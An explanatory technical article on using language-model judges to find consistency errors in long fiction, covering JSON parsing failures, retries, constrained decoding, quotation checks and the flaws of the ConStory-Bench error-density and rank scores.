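JSON requires a backslash before every straight double quotation mark inside a text and a special code for every line break. Quotations from fiction, unlike one-word verdicts, often need such escaping because they contain dialogue or run over more than one paragraph. Suppose a judge escapes each quotation mark correctly 99.5% of the time and its mistakes are independent. A reply with 20 records, each containing one line of dialogue, has 40 marks to escape, and about 18% of such replies would fail to parse.

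Curved quotation marks need no backslash. But a judge may copy a curved mark from the story as a straight one, which creates the same problem. Even if the judge escapes the straight mark, the quotation no longer matches the story exactly.

Long replies can also hit the output limit. Services measure this limit in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The full record of Ada's swim takes roughly 130 tokens, so a limit of 4,096 tokens fits about 30 such records. Some services also count the model's hidden reasoning towards the limit, which leaves less room.

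ConStory-Checker probably produced few very long lists. The highest average in the main results is 0.84 recorded errors per story, for DOME, a system that writes from an outline. Even in the test with planted errors, the judge raised 622 flags across what should be 1,000 replies, one for each pairing of prompt and story.

Escaping errors are still a concern because they mostly affect replies that contain a quotation, while an empty list has nothing to escape. If they were the main cause of parsing failures, most unreadable replies would come from stories in which the judge had found an inconsistency. A program that treats an unreadable reply as an empty list would discard those findings and make the stories look more consistent.

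In NC-Bench (2026), a judge compares fiction with a reference list of facts about its world. The judge writes a separate XML element for each violation, with the ID of the contradicted entry, the wrong detail, the paragraph number and the exact words from the text. XML also needs special codes for some quotation marks, but if one element is malformed, a program that reads the elements one at a time loses only that element.

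### Types of failure

The right remedy depends on what is wrong with the reply.

| Failure | Example for Ada's story | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No JSON | The judge writes "The story is consistent", or refuses to read it | Retry, or record that there is no answer |
| Wrapped JSON | A correct object stands inside a code fence or after a sentence | Cut out the object |
| Broken syntax | Ada's words to the policeman contain unescaped quotation marks | Repair by rule, or retry |
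| Cut-off output | The reply ends halfway through the sentence about the lighthouse | Keep the finished records and mark the reply as incomplete |
| Wrong fields | The judge writes `quote` instead of `fact_quote` | Map the name, or retry |
| Schema instead of an answer | The judge returns the field definitions | Retry |
| Valid JSON with wrong content | The record treats Ada's lie about Jonas as a contradiction | Check the record against the story |

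A judge could refuse to read some fiction, such as a violent story, because of content filters. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) had to drop OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini as judges because filters blocked some of the material, which included harmful and illegal requests. Li and colleagues obtained only 1,774 stories from GPT-4o for their 2,000 story prompts, and they attribute such gaps to safety filtering.

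Wrong field names can lose data without causing an error. Verma's pipeline uses Pydantic's default setting, which ignores fields that aren't in the schema. A schema for ConStory-Checker has to make `contradiction_pair` optional, because an abandoned plot element has only one passage to quote. If the judge writes `contradiction_quote` instead, the record still passes validation, but Pydantic drops the second quotation.

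A judge that copies the prompt instead of answering can be just as hard to notice. Verma could detect this because the models returned schema keywords such as `properties` and `required`. ConStory-Checker's prompts instead contain filled-in sample records, including one about a woman named Elena whose eyes change from green to brown. A copy of that record would be valid JSON with all the right fields, so the program would have to search the story for the quotation to detect the copying.

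### Measured failure rates

Li and colleagues report no parse-failure rate for ConStory-Checker. The rates below come from question answering and from judges of chatbot answers, not from fiction. Replies in those settings are shorter and seldom need to quote dialogue.

Verma tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 on general-knowledge and financial questions. For each question, a model had to identify the people, places or other things involved, gather facts about them, and write an answer. Verma gave each step its own schema and told the model to return only JSON, without code fences. Of 3,997 attempts, including retries, 1,126 failed (28.2%). Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 878 of these failures, and the failure rate for the other eight models was 9.3%.

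The table covers the main version of the schema. Percentages in the last column are shares of that model's failures.

| Model | Attempts | Failed | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,329 | 66.1% | Code fence (72.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 313 | 21.4% | Code fence (61.2%) |
| GPT-4o | 250 | 16.0% | Schema instead of an answer (72.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 178 | 15.7% | Text too long for its field (64.3%) |
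| GPT-4o mini | 242 | 13.6% | Identifier in the wrong form (66.7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 266 | 5.3% | Identifier in the wrong form (85.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 265 | 4.9% | Text too long for its field (76.9%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 266 | 4.1% | Identifier in the wrong form (72.7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 3.5% | Identifier in the wrong form (88.9%) |

GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Sonnet 4.6 failed at similar rates but for different reasons. A program that strips code fences would not fix the main failures of any of the three. The shares for the best models are based on very few failures; Sol, for example, had only nine.

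Code fences accounted for 681 of the 1,126 failures. When Verma removed the fences and checked the contents again, 48.0% passed. The other 354 replies broke another rule, and in 327 of them a text was too long for its field. A second problem appeared in 54.7% of Haiku's fenced replies, compared with 9.8% of Sonnet 5's. ConStory-Checker's prompts set no length limits, so a larger share of its replies would probably pass once the fences were removed.

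Almost no replies had broken syntax. All 681 fenced replies parsed as JSON once the fence was removed. Verma classed only one reply as a parse error, and it was empty because Sonnet 5 had used its full 4,096 tokens without producing any visible text. This suggests that recent models rarely forget a bracket or a comma. It is weak evidence about replies that quote dialogue, though, because the schema limited most text fields to 400 characters and the tasks gave the models little reason to quote speech.

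Settings can affect parsing as much as the choice of model does. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), two judges compared pairs of chatbot answers and had to end with a verdict of A, B or tie. About 24% of the replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro had no readable verdict, compared with almost none from Claude Haiku 4.5, because Gemini reached the limit of 4,096 tokens before giving its verdict. An explanation of this kind normally takes a few hundred tokens, and Ayyagari attributes the overrun to the model repeating itself in a loop.

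Ayyagari had set Gemini's reasoning budget to 128 tokens, the lowest value the model accepts, and thinks a normal budget would probably have prevented the loops, so the 24% is a poor estimate of how often Gemini fails under ordinary settings. When Ayyagari enforced a schema in the main experiment, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge and benchmark. Failures also depend on the requested format. Ayyagari's program could read almost all of Haiku's replies when it looked for a verdict in ordinary text, but in Verma's test, which required bare JSON, Haiku wrapped every first attempt in a code fence.

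Biskupski and Kleber compared four reply formats across 37 mostly small or older models, using 15 items about harm to a company's brand. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.5 to test whether the models would still follow the format. Most models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably wrote a verdict in double square brackets or included a JSON object somewhere in the reply. Only a few consistently returned JSON with no other text, so a parser that accepts only pure JSON would have rejected many answers that a more lenient parser could read. Instructions to put the verdict at the end produced mixed results.

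Biskupski and Kleber kept models that produced valid JSON in at least 90% of replies, which left 30 of the 37. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro often left out closing brackets or put spaces inside field names, but they did not want to lose such a capable model, so they made their parser more tolerant. That was reasonable, but it shows that a failure rate depends on the parser as well as the model.

Broadwater's result is the most favourable, with no unreadable verdicts in 72,620. Some replies may still have been invalid JSON, because the search for a label could find one in a broken reply. It also helped that the judge gave its label before its reason, since a reply that ran out of space partway through the reason would still contain the label. Ayyagari's judges explained first, so a cut-off reply lost the verdict.

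### Retry and repair

Retrying repaired most of the failures in Verma's test. Haiku's first attempt failed at every step of every run, 475 in all. On the second attempt, after receiving the error message, it passed at 240 steps, while 165 replies still had a fence. It eventually passed at 451 of the 475 steps. Every retry included the error message, so the test can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of simply trying again.

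The remaining 24 all failed because a field's text was too long, and in each case the same field had already been too long on the first attempt. Because of the fence, Haiku's first error messages reported only that the reply was not readable as JSON, so it usually received no message about the length limit until it had one attempt left. Across all models, 354 of 1,101 retry messages had this defect. Verma recommends removing the fence before checking the reply, so that the message lists every problem, but did not test whether this leads to more repairs.

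Stronger instructions may reduce code fences, but the parser still needs to accept fenced replies. Verma also tested Haiku with a prompt that prohibited fences in capital letters and another that gave an example of a correct and an incorrect reply. Fences appeared in 33.9% of attempts with the first and 25.0% with the second, compared with 49.0% with the original prompt. The comparison was small and did not match the questions across prompts, so it can't show how much of the difference the prompts caused.

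Retries work less well when the same input keeps causing the failure. In Ayyagari's pilot, most items had at least nine readable verdicts from Gemini in ten runs, but only about 27% would have if each reply had failed independently with a probability of 24%. The failures must have been concentrated on a minority of items, one of which failed all ten times. Three retries would leave only 0.3% of requests without an answer if failures were independent, but considerably more if they were as concentrated as these.

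Retrying a judge of long stories means having it read the whole story again, and its new judgment may list different contradictions. Sending only the broken reply to a model and asking it to correct the syntax uses fewer tokens. Without the story, the model can't search for other contradictions, but it might still drop a record or alter a quotation. A program can check for both by comparing the number of records with the original reply and searching that reply for each quotation.

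A cut-off reply usually contains some complete records. The program can keep these, but it should mark the reply as incomplete because the missing part may have listed more errors.

Even a low failure rate adds up when a judge sends several requests per story. ConStory-Checker needs five readable replies for a complete result. If 1% of replies failed independently, 4.9% of stories would lack results for at least one category of error. At the 24% failure rate in Ayyagari's pilot, about 75% of stories would.

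## Forcing valid JSON and what it does to the judgment

Constrained decoding prevents most format failures. While the judge generates its reply, software blocks every token that would break the required format. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic include this in their structured-output modes, where the developer supplies a JSON schema with the request.

### From a schema to a single token

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one. Constrained decoding changes this process as follows:

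1. Before the reply starts, software compiles the schema into a grammar, which specifies what can come next at every point in the reply.
2. At each step, a mask sets the probability of every token that the grammar forbids to zero.
3. The software divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It picks one of the remaining tokens and moves to the next point in the grammar.

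Suppose the schema allows only `skill_fluctuation` and `simultaneity_paradox` in the judge's `error_category` field. The table uses invented probabilities to show how the mask would change the first token of that field in two records about Ada's story.

| First token | Swim, before mask | Swim, after mask | Lie about Jonas, before mask | Lie about Jonas, after mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `skill` | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
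| `simult` | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| `ability` | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `none` | 0.05 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

In the record about the swim, the mask removes category names that the program would not recognize. In the record about the lie, the most likely token was `none`, which would have retracted the reported inconsistency. The schema does not allow `none`, so the judge will probably report a simultaneity error, even though it had given that category a probability of only 15%.

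Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, derive when a mask can lower accuracy. Let Z₁ be the sum from step 3 for the first token of an answer, Z₂ the sum for the second, and so on. If the schema allows an answer Y, the mask changes its probability from P(Y) to

P_C(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

None of these sums exceeds 1, so the mask can't make a correct answer less likely as long as the schema allows that answer. If the schema excludes the correct answer, as with `none`, its probability falls to zero. The proof takes the reasoning before the answer as given, so it doesn't show that a model reasons equally well when it has to write its reasoning inside JSON.

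The mask also doesn't ensure that the judge copies dialogue correctly. If the judge leaves out the backslash before Ada's opening quotation mark, the quotation mark ends the string, so the grammar blocks the J of "Jonas" and forces the judge to continue with the next field. The reply parses, but `fact_quote` is empty. Without the mask, the program would at least have detected a syntax error.

### Valid replies with wrong or missing content

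In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five open models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on only 14 tasks, such as extracting the items from a receipt. Without constraints, the worst model's replies matched the schema on 11 of the 14 tasks (78.6%), and the best result was all 14. With constraints, every model's replies matched on all 14.

The content improved too. Two models had written the prices on the receipt as text, and forcing them to write numbers made the answers correct. But when Qwen3-0.6B had to request both a web search and an email, it requested only the search, with or without constraints. The constraints didn't prevent this because the schema accepted a list with one entry. Llama 3.2 1B requested both under one of the two constraint programs, but its email body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

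Schema validation also doesn't show whether a judge's list is complete. An empty list is valid for every story, including one full of contradictions. Requiring at least one record would be worse, because the judge would then have to report an error even in a consistent story.

Larger schemas cause other problems. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on extracting data from 35 PDF documents. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of 210 replies were valid (51%). With the vendors' structured-output modes, which should guarantee valid replies, only 77 were valid (37%).

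Most of this drop came from the résumé schema, which all three vendors rejected. It had produced 26 valid replies in the prompt-only test. Each vendor supports only part of the JSON Schema standard. For example, Anthropic's mode excludes schemas that refer to themselves, and Google's may reject very large or deeply nested ones. With the structured modes, GPT-5.2's score on research papers, which contain long lists of citations, rose from 6.2% to 51.0%, but GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%.

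No model produced a valid reply for the largest schema, a financial report with 369 fields, in either mode. A mask cannot extend the output limit, and it can prevent a model from finishing early. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that a model running out of space cannot stop cleanly, because the grammar still requires the remaining mandatory fields.

ConStory-Checker's schemas would be much simpler. The largest, for timeline and plot errors, needs six lists of records, all with the same seven text fields. A vendor would probably accept this schema, and a developer can check with a single request.

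Verma points out that JSON Schema can't express checks that compare one field with another, so a decoder can't enforce them. For a story judge, these include checking that the two quotations differ and that the contradiction comes later in the story than the fact it contradicts. The program has to run these checks after it receives the reply, and also check that the quotations occur in the story.

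### The dispute over format and reasoning

A required format might also make the judgment itself worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the dispute over this by testing five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 76.0% correctly in ordinary text and 49.3% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. Almost all of its replies could be parsed, so parsing doesn't explain the drop. Claude 3 Haiku fell further, from 86.5% to 23.4%, but about 60% of its JSON replies on this task had parsing errors, which could account for most of the loss.

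The format did not hurt every task. JSON mode, which guarantees valid JSON but doesn't enforce a schema, considerably improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's results when it had to choose among 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers prevents mistakes in classification, while a rigid format interferes with step-by-step reasoning.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed these results on behalf of .txt, a company that makes structured-generation software. Nguyen and colleagues cite it for the objection that the comparison between constrained and unconstrained outputs was unfair. If the two conditions use different prompts or require different answers, a gap between their results doesn't isolate the effect of the mask.

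*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it with a mask, by using the same prompt with and without the mask. For six open models on maths, science and logic questions, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant loss, 36 had a significant loss even without the mask. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing from the request alone.

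*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports a very different result for the same Claude model. On hard competition maths, Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% in free text and 52.5% in JSON, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89% in both. The difference between the two studies probably comes from the schema. Lee and colleagues' formats had one part for reasoning and one for the answer. Fan's schema also required the model to describe the problem, the known values and the approach, and to verify each step, and many of Haiku's replies ran out of tokens.

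Running out of tokens can't be the only cause, however. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points in Fan's test even with four times the token limit and no cut-off replies. Fan also compared several ways of getting structured output from this model:

| Reply format | Accuracy on hard maths |
|---|---|
| Free text | 60% |
| JSON mode without a schema | 51% |
| Long schema in the prompt | 34% |
| Forced function call | 10% |

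When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to reply with a function call, which is a structured request to another program, the model wrote only the values for the request, with no reasoning before them. The gap between free text and JSON mode is small enough to be due to chance.

Nguyen and colleagues re-examined the question in October 2026 with eleven open models. With the prompt and the expected format held fixed, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding. Some of the largest gains mainly reflect strict scoring. Gemma 2 9B's score on grade-school maths in JSON rose from 0% to 86.7%, but only 0.2% of its unconstrained replies had parsed, and the scoring rejected even correct JSON inside a code fence. The comparison is fairer when the model reasons in ordinary text and then gives its answer in JSON. In that setup, almost all of Gemma's replies parsed, and the constraint raised its score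 from 82.9% to 86.7%.

Most of the remaining benefit came from excluding impossible answers. In one task, a model had to join the last letters of four names. Enforcing the JSON format left Llama 3 8B's score at 53.6%, but also requiring the answer to have exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%.

These studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The mask itself seems to do little harm if the schema is small and allows the right answer. Having to reason inside a format can lower accuracy, especially for weaker models and long schemas. Fan still found a smaller loss in a strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, whose accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from the AIME, a difficult maths competition.

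The claim that ConStory-Checker's format reduces its accuracy only slightly is an inference, because none of the experiments used a judge of fiction and most of the tasks have a single short answer. ConStory-Checker's judge, o4-mini, generates hidden reasoning before the visible reply, and such reasoning removed most of the loss for the open models that Lee and colleagues tested on maths and science questions. A small judge without hidden reasoning would be more likely to lose accuracy, because it would have to search 10,000 words while filling in the fields.

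### Explanation before or after the verdict

A model generates the fields of a record in order, so a later field can't change an earlier one. In ConStory-Checker's record, the explanation comes last, after the judge has chosen the two quotations and the type of error. If the explanation then attributes the contradiction to a lie by the character Ada, the judge has already listed it as an error.

Tam and colleagues found an extreme case of this problem. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to join the last letters of words in JSON mode, it put the answer before the reasoning in every reply, so the reasoning could not improve the answer. It scored significantly lower than when it was given only a prompt requesting JSON.

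For judges, the evidence is mixed. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B judge whether answers to medical and science questions met given criteria. The models returned JSON with the explanation before the verdict, after it, or left out. Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken explanation and then follow it.

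The "correct" verdicts in this test came from a majority vote of three stronger models, so accuracy here means agreement with those models. The explanations also matched the verdicts more often when the model gave its verdict first. A model can easily justify a decision it has already made, and doing so doesn't make the decision more likely to be right.

Verdict-first judges correctly accepted more of the criteria that an answer met, but also wrongly accepted more that it did not meet. The effect on story judges is unclear because it depends on why this happened. If the judges had become more inclined to answer "yes", a story judge would flag more contradictions, both real and false, but if they had become more generous towards the text, it would flag fewer.

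*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that removing the explanation made most judges less consistent when they compared answers. On the harder comparisons, Qwen3-30B's results worsened by 52%, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 did as well or better. The test measured whether a judge's verdicts were consistent with one another, not whether they were correct.

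Whether a story judge should give its reasoning before or after its verdict may depend on the type of error. Ada's swim contradicts a plain statement, and a capable judge can probably recognize that without writing anything first. A timeline error often requires a calculation, such as working out from several passages when a character was in middle school, so reasoning first is more likely to help, as it does in maths. No study has compared the two orders on fiction.

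### Free text first, JSON in a second call

Another way to keep the format from interfering is to let the model answer in ordinary text, then convert the answer to JSON with a second call. Tam and colleagues found that this was almost as accurate as free text for most models. Lee and colleagues found that it did significantly better than direct structured output in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worse in two. Hidden reasoning helped in 43 comparisons but hurt in 11.

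A single call can also do both. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, let the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, which switches the constraint on. In the October re-examination, this method added fewer than 15 tokens to a reply, while two calls nearly doubled the number of tokens. On grade-school maths, it was at least as accurate as two calls for most models. It requires control over the decoder, so it is more practical for open models than for vendors' services.

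Fan tested a prompt-only version in which the model solves the problem in prose, writes a separator, and then gives the JSON. This recovered about 80% of Haiku 4.5's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's.

For a story judge, the second call should take little compute, because the converter needs only the judge's notes and not the 10,000-word story. The notes can include suspicions the judge rejected, such as "Jonas is in the attic, but Ada was lying to the policeman," which the converter has to leave out. A weak converter might include them anyway, and the program still has to check the converter's quotations.

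### A record that allows the judge to change its mind

These findings suggest a different record for story judges, although nobody has tested it on fiction. The program numbers the sentences of the story, and the judge gives two numbers, its reasoning, and only then a verdict:

```json
{
  "earlier_sentence": 3,
  "later_sentence": 4,
  "reasoning": "Ada says Jonas has sailed, but he is in the attic. She is lying to the policeman.",
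  "contradiction": false
}
```

The program discards records whose verdict is `false`, so the judge can examine a suspicious pair without having to report it. ConStory-Checker's record doesn't allow this. The error type could follow the verdict, with "none" as an option.

With sentence numbers, the judge doesn't have to copy dialogue, and the schema can restrict the numbers to sentences that exist, much like the four-letter rule in the test by Nguyen and colleagues. But a wrong number still points to a real sentence, so the program would not detect the mistake. Asking the judge for the first few words of each cited sentence as well would let the program check the number.

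The labels in the schema should also match those in the prompt. In a small test, Nguyen and colleagues prompted four models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, but the mask allowed only other words, such as "enjoyable" or "disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 percentage points, depending on the model, even though the permitted words could express the same judgment. ConStory-Checker's prompts already use two names for some types of error, so a schema with a third name could cause a similar loss.

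## From flagged contradictions to a score

After parsing, the program has a list of records, each with one or two quotations and a reason. Before counting them, it should check that the quotations occur in the story and that no two records describe the same inconsistency. It then has to convert the count into a score that adjusts for story length. Choices at each step can change which model looks more consistent.

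### Checking the quotations

The simplest check searches the story for the exact text of each quotation. It rejects some genuine quotations, because language models often change a text while copying it. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they tend to correct typos, change capitalization and fix factual mistakes. Fixing factual mistakes is a particular problem in a judge that is meant to report them.

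No study has measured how often a judge of fiction invents quotations, but there are figures from other fields. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models answer medical questions and support each claim with a word-for-word quotation from clinical guidelines. Their check ignored differences in case and formatting and allowed an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed, compared with 98.9% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. In *VetScore* (2026), on veterinary questions, 93% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's quotations matched exactly, compared with 42% of Mistral Small 4's. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 80% with exact matching to 93% with a looser rule, mainly because it often shortened quotations with an ellipsis.

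A quotation can fail the search without being invented. *VetScore* labelled 100 unmatched quotations by hand and found that 37 differed from the source only in formatting, 44 were faithful paraphrases, and 19 were at least partly fabricated. A quotation can also fail because the program searches the wrong text. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) checked 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals and found 90.1% of them word for word. About 246,000 of the roughly 536,000 failures occurred because the model had quoted a different database field from the one the program searched. A program that checks a story judge's quotations should therefore search exactly the text that the judge received, including chapter headings.

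Fuzzy matching accepts a quotation if it is similar enough to some passage in the source. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025), the study closest to fiction, asked models to find the passage of a novel that a piece of literary criticism quotes. It required a similarity of 95 out of 100, a threshold chosen after inspecting results by hand. The threshold affects the measured rate of invented quotations. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted evidence from climate papers, and 7.7% of its quotations failed at a threshold of 80 and 6.1% at 70. Without the passages in which the model interpreted tables and figures, the rates were 1.4% and 0.6%.

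For contradictions, even a threshold of 95 can be too loose. Suppose the story about Ada said she "had learned to swim", and the judge misquoted this as "had never learned to swim". The misquoted sentence would contradict her swim to the lighthouse. One common similarity score doubles the number of characters that match in order and divides by the combined length of the two texts. The real sentence would have 75 characters and the misquoted one 81, so the score would be 2 × 75 / 156, or 96%, which is above the threshold.

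A safer program would first standardize quotation marks, spaces and capital letters, then require an exact match. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, the program can search for the parts separately and check that they occur in the right order and close together. The omitted text still needs checking, because it might contain the sentence in which Ada paints her door. For the remaining quotations, fuzzy matching can find the nearest passage so a person or a second model can compare the wording. Automatically deleting the records with unmatched quotations would also remove real contradictions that the judge had paraphrased.

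A judge can quote a text accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In the medical test, 98.0% of Claude Opus 5's claims had at least one verified quotation, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. The paper on ConStory-Bench doesn't describe a check that quotations are genuine, and such a check would not remove the doubtful record about the opera house if both of its quotations are in the story.

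### Locating passages and merging duplicates

The search also provides the character-level positions that ConStory-Checker's prompts do not request. Asking the judge for them would not help much, because models count badly. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* calls such positions "informed guesses". It is more reliable to have the judge quote the text and let the program find where it starts and ends. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) takes this approach, defining each annotation by its start and end but having the model return only the text, a reason and a category.

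A short quotation can occur more than once in a story. If a character says "I know" in six places, the program can use the judge's paragraph reference to choose among them. If the reference doesn't narrow them to one, the program should mark the position as uncertain. Otherwise, any analysis of where contradictions occur will include some arbitrary positions.

The program can use the positions of quoted passages to find duplicates across the five category prompts. Two records probably describe the same inconsistency if their passages overlap, in either order, and they concern the same thing. For example, Ada's swim might appear in one record as a causeless effect with one quotation, and in another as a skill fluctuation with two. The program should merge these records even though only one passage overlaps. Overlap alone isn't enough, because a single pair of sentences can contain two separate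 errors, such as one in a character's eye colour and another in their age.

The score also needs a rule for repeated details. If a story calls a man's eyes blue twice and green three times, six pairs of passages conflict. A judge could report any number of these pairs, so a score that counts pairs could make this one slip look worse than several unrelated ones. Counting the slip once makes more sense if the score is meant to measure how many facts the writer lost track of.

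Unmerged duplicates in ConStory-Bench could affect the correlations between error types as well as the totals. Li and colleagues found that stories with more factual errors also tended to have more characterization errors (a correlation of 0.30) and more world-building errors (0.26), and they suggest that these errors share underlying causes. Double counting would produce the same pattern, because one contradiction could appear under two categories. Differences in length would too, since longer stories have more room for every kind of error.

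### Error density

ConStory-Bench calls its main score Consistency Error Density, or CED. For one story, it is the number of errors per 10,000 words:

CED = errors / (words / 10,000)

The paper defines a model's score as the average of this value over all its stories, but its worked example calculates the score differently. The example has five stories, shown here with their densities.

| Story | Words | Errors | Errors per 10,000 words |
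|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 2 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32,800 | 6 | |

In the example, dividing total errors by total words gives a pooled density of 6 / 3.28 = 1.83, while averaging the five densities gives 7.17 / 5 = 1.43. The pooled density weights every word equally, but the average weights every story equally, so the clean 800-word story counts as much as the 10,000-word one.

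In the published results, most models' overall score is clearly higher than their average number of errors divided by their average number of words. The table compares the two for five models. The pooled column is calculated from the paper's rounded averages.

| Model | Published overall CED | Pooled errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.113 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 0.41 |
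| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 0.36 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 0.40 |
| Suri-i-ORPO | 2.445 | 1.40 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks second in this group by the published score but fourth by the pooled rate, behind LongWriter-Zero, a model trained to write long texts. If the published scores are averages over stories, these models' shorter stories must have had higher error densities than their longer ones. A single error in an 800-word story gives a density of 12.5 errors per 10,000 words, so a few flawed short stories can noticeably raise an average.

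The published category scores nearly always add up to the pooled rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's five categories sum to 0.416, while its overall score is 0.520. The category scores seem to be calculated differently from the overall score, so dividing a category score by the overall score does not give that category's share of the errors.

Averages over a small number of stories are especially unreliable. *ConWriter* reports that its system lowered the error density of Qwen3.5-Plus by 78.76% at a target length of 3,000 words, from 0.1657 to 0.0352. Each figure is an average over 20 stories. One flag in a story of about 3,020 words would produce the first figure, and one in a story of about 14,200 words would produce the second. The judge therefore seems to have flagged one error in each set, with the whole improvement coming from the difference in length between the two flagged stories.

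### Group Relative Rank

Error density can't distinguish a clean 8,000-word story from a clean 800-word one, even though the prompt asked for at least 8,000 words. Some prompts also cause more errors than others. Li and colleagues therefore added a second score, Group Relative Rank (GRR). For every story that a model writes, they calculate

Q = words / (1 + errors)

They rank the models by Q on each prompt and average each model's ranks over the prompts it completed. A lower average is better.

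Q depends heavily on length. A 9,000-word story with one error has a Q of 4,500 and ranks above an error-free story of 4,000 words. A story of 13,393 words, the average for LongWriter-Zero, could contain nine errors and still rank above an error-free story of 1,241 words, the average for GPT-4o.

Longer stories score higher even if their errors increase in proportion to their length. At one error per 10,000 words, a 5,000-word story has 0.5 expected errors and a 20,000-word story has 2, so Q is 3,333 for the shorter story and 6,667 for the longer one. In general, if a model makes ρ errors per word, Q for a story of *w* words is roughly *w* / (1 + ρ*w*), which keeps rising with *w* towards a limit of 1/ρ.

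The results show this effect. LongWriter-Zero has a GRR of 5.45 and Gemini 2.5 Pro has 7.79, although LongWriter-Zero's published error density is more than twice as high (0.669 against 0.305). Its stories also average well over the requested maximum of 10,000 words, and the formula rewards the excess. Capping the word count at the requested length would remove that reward, but the formula would still favour a flawed 9,000-word story over a clean 4,000-word one.

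It is reasonable to measure whether a model follows the length instruction, but a score that combines this with errors can't show whether the model is good at meeting the length or at avoiding errors. In addition, the first error halves Q, while a tenth lowers it by only 9%. One false alarm in a clean story therefore lowers a model's score more than several additional errors in a story that already has many.

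### What to do with unreadable replies

If the judge's reply cannot be parsed, the number of errors is unknown, so counting the reply as an empty list favours models whose stories tend to make the judge produce invalid JSON.

A 10% failure rate is realistic for a model that receives only a written instruction to return JSON. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invented references, obtained well-formed JSON in 20,653 of 22,800 replies, a failure rate of 9.4%. The following example uses invented numbers and one reply per story:

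- Model A writes 100 stories of 10,000 words. The judge lists 50 errors in 40 of them, a density of 0.50, but ten replies are unreadable.
- Model B also writes 100 stories of 10,000 words. The judge lists 45 errors, a density of 0.45, and all replies are readable.

Model B is therefore more consistent by the judge's own count. The table shows the score Model A would receive under two assumptions. If parsing failures are random, the ten unreadable replies contain 5 errors, their proportional share. If parsing fails only on replies that list errors, the ten replies contain 15. The retry recovers eight of the ten, which contain 4 errors under the first assumption and 12 under the second.

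| Treatment of the ten replies | Random failures | Failures only where the judge found errors |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as no errors | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Exclude the stories | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Retry, then exclude the two that still fail | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Bounds without a retry | 0.45–0.85 | 0.35–0.75 |
| Bounds after the retry | 0.49–0.57 | 0.47–0.55 |

Counting unreadable replies as finding no contradictions makes Model A look better than it is, whether the failures are random or depend on what the judge found. Excluding those replies works if the failures are random. If they depend on what the judge found, exclusion gives Model A a score of 0.39, which wrongly ranks it ahead of Model B. Retrying raises the score to 0.48 and correctly ranks Model A behind Model B.

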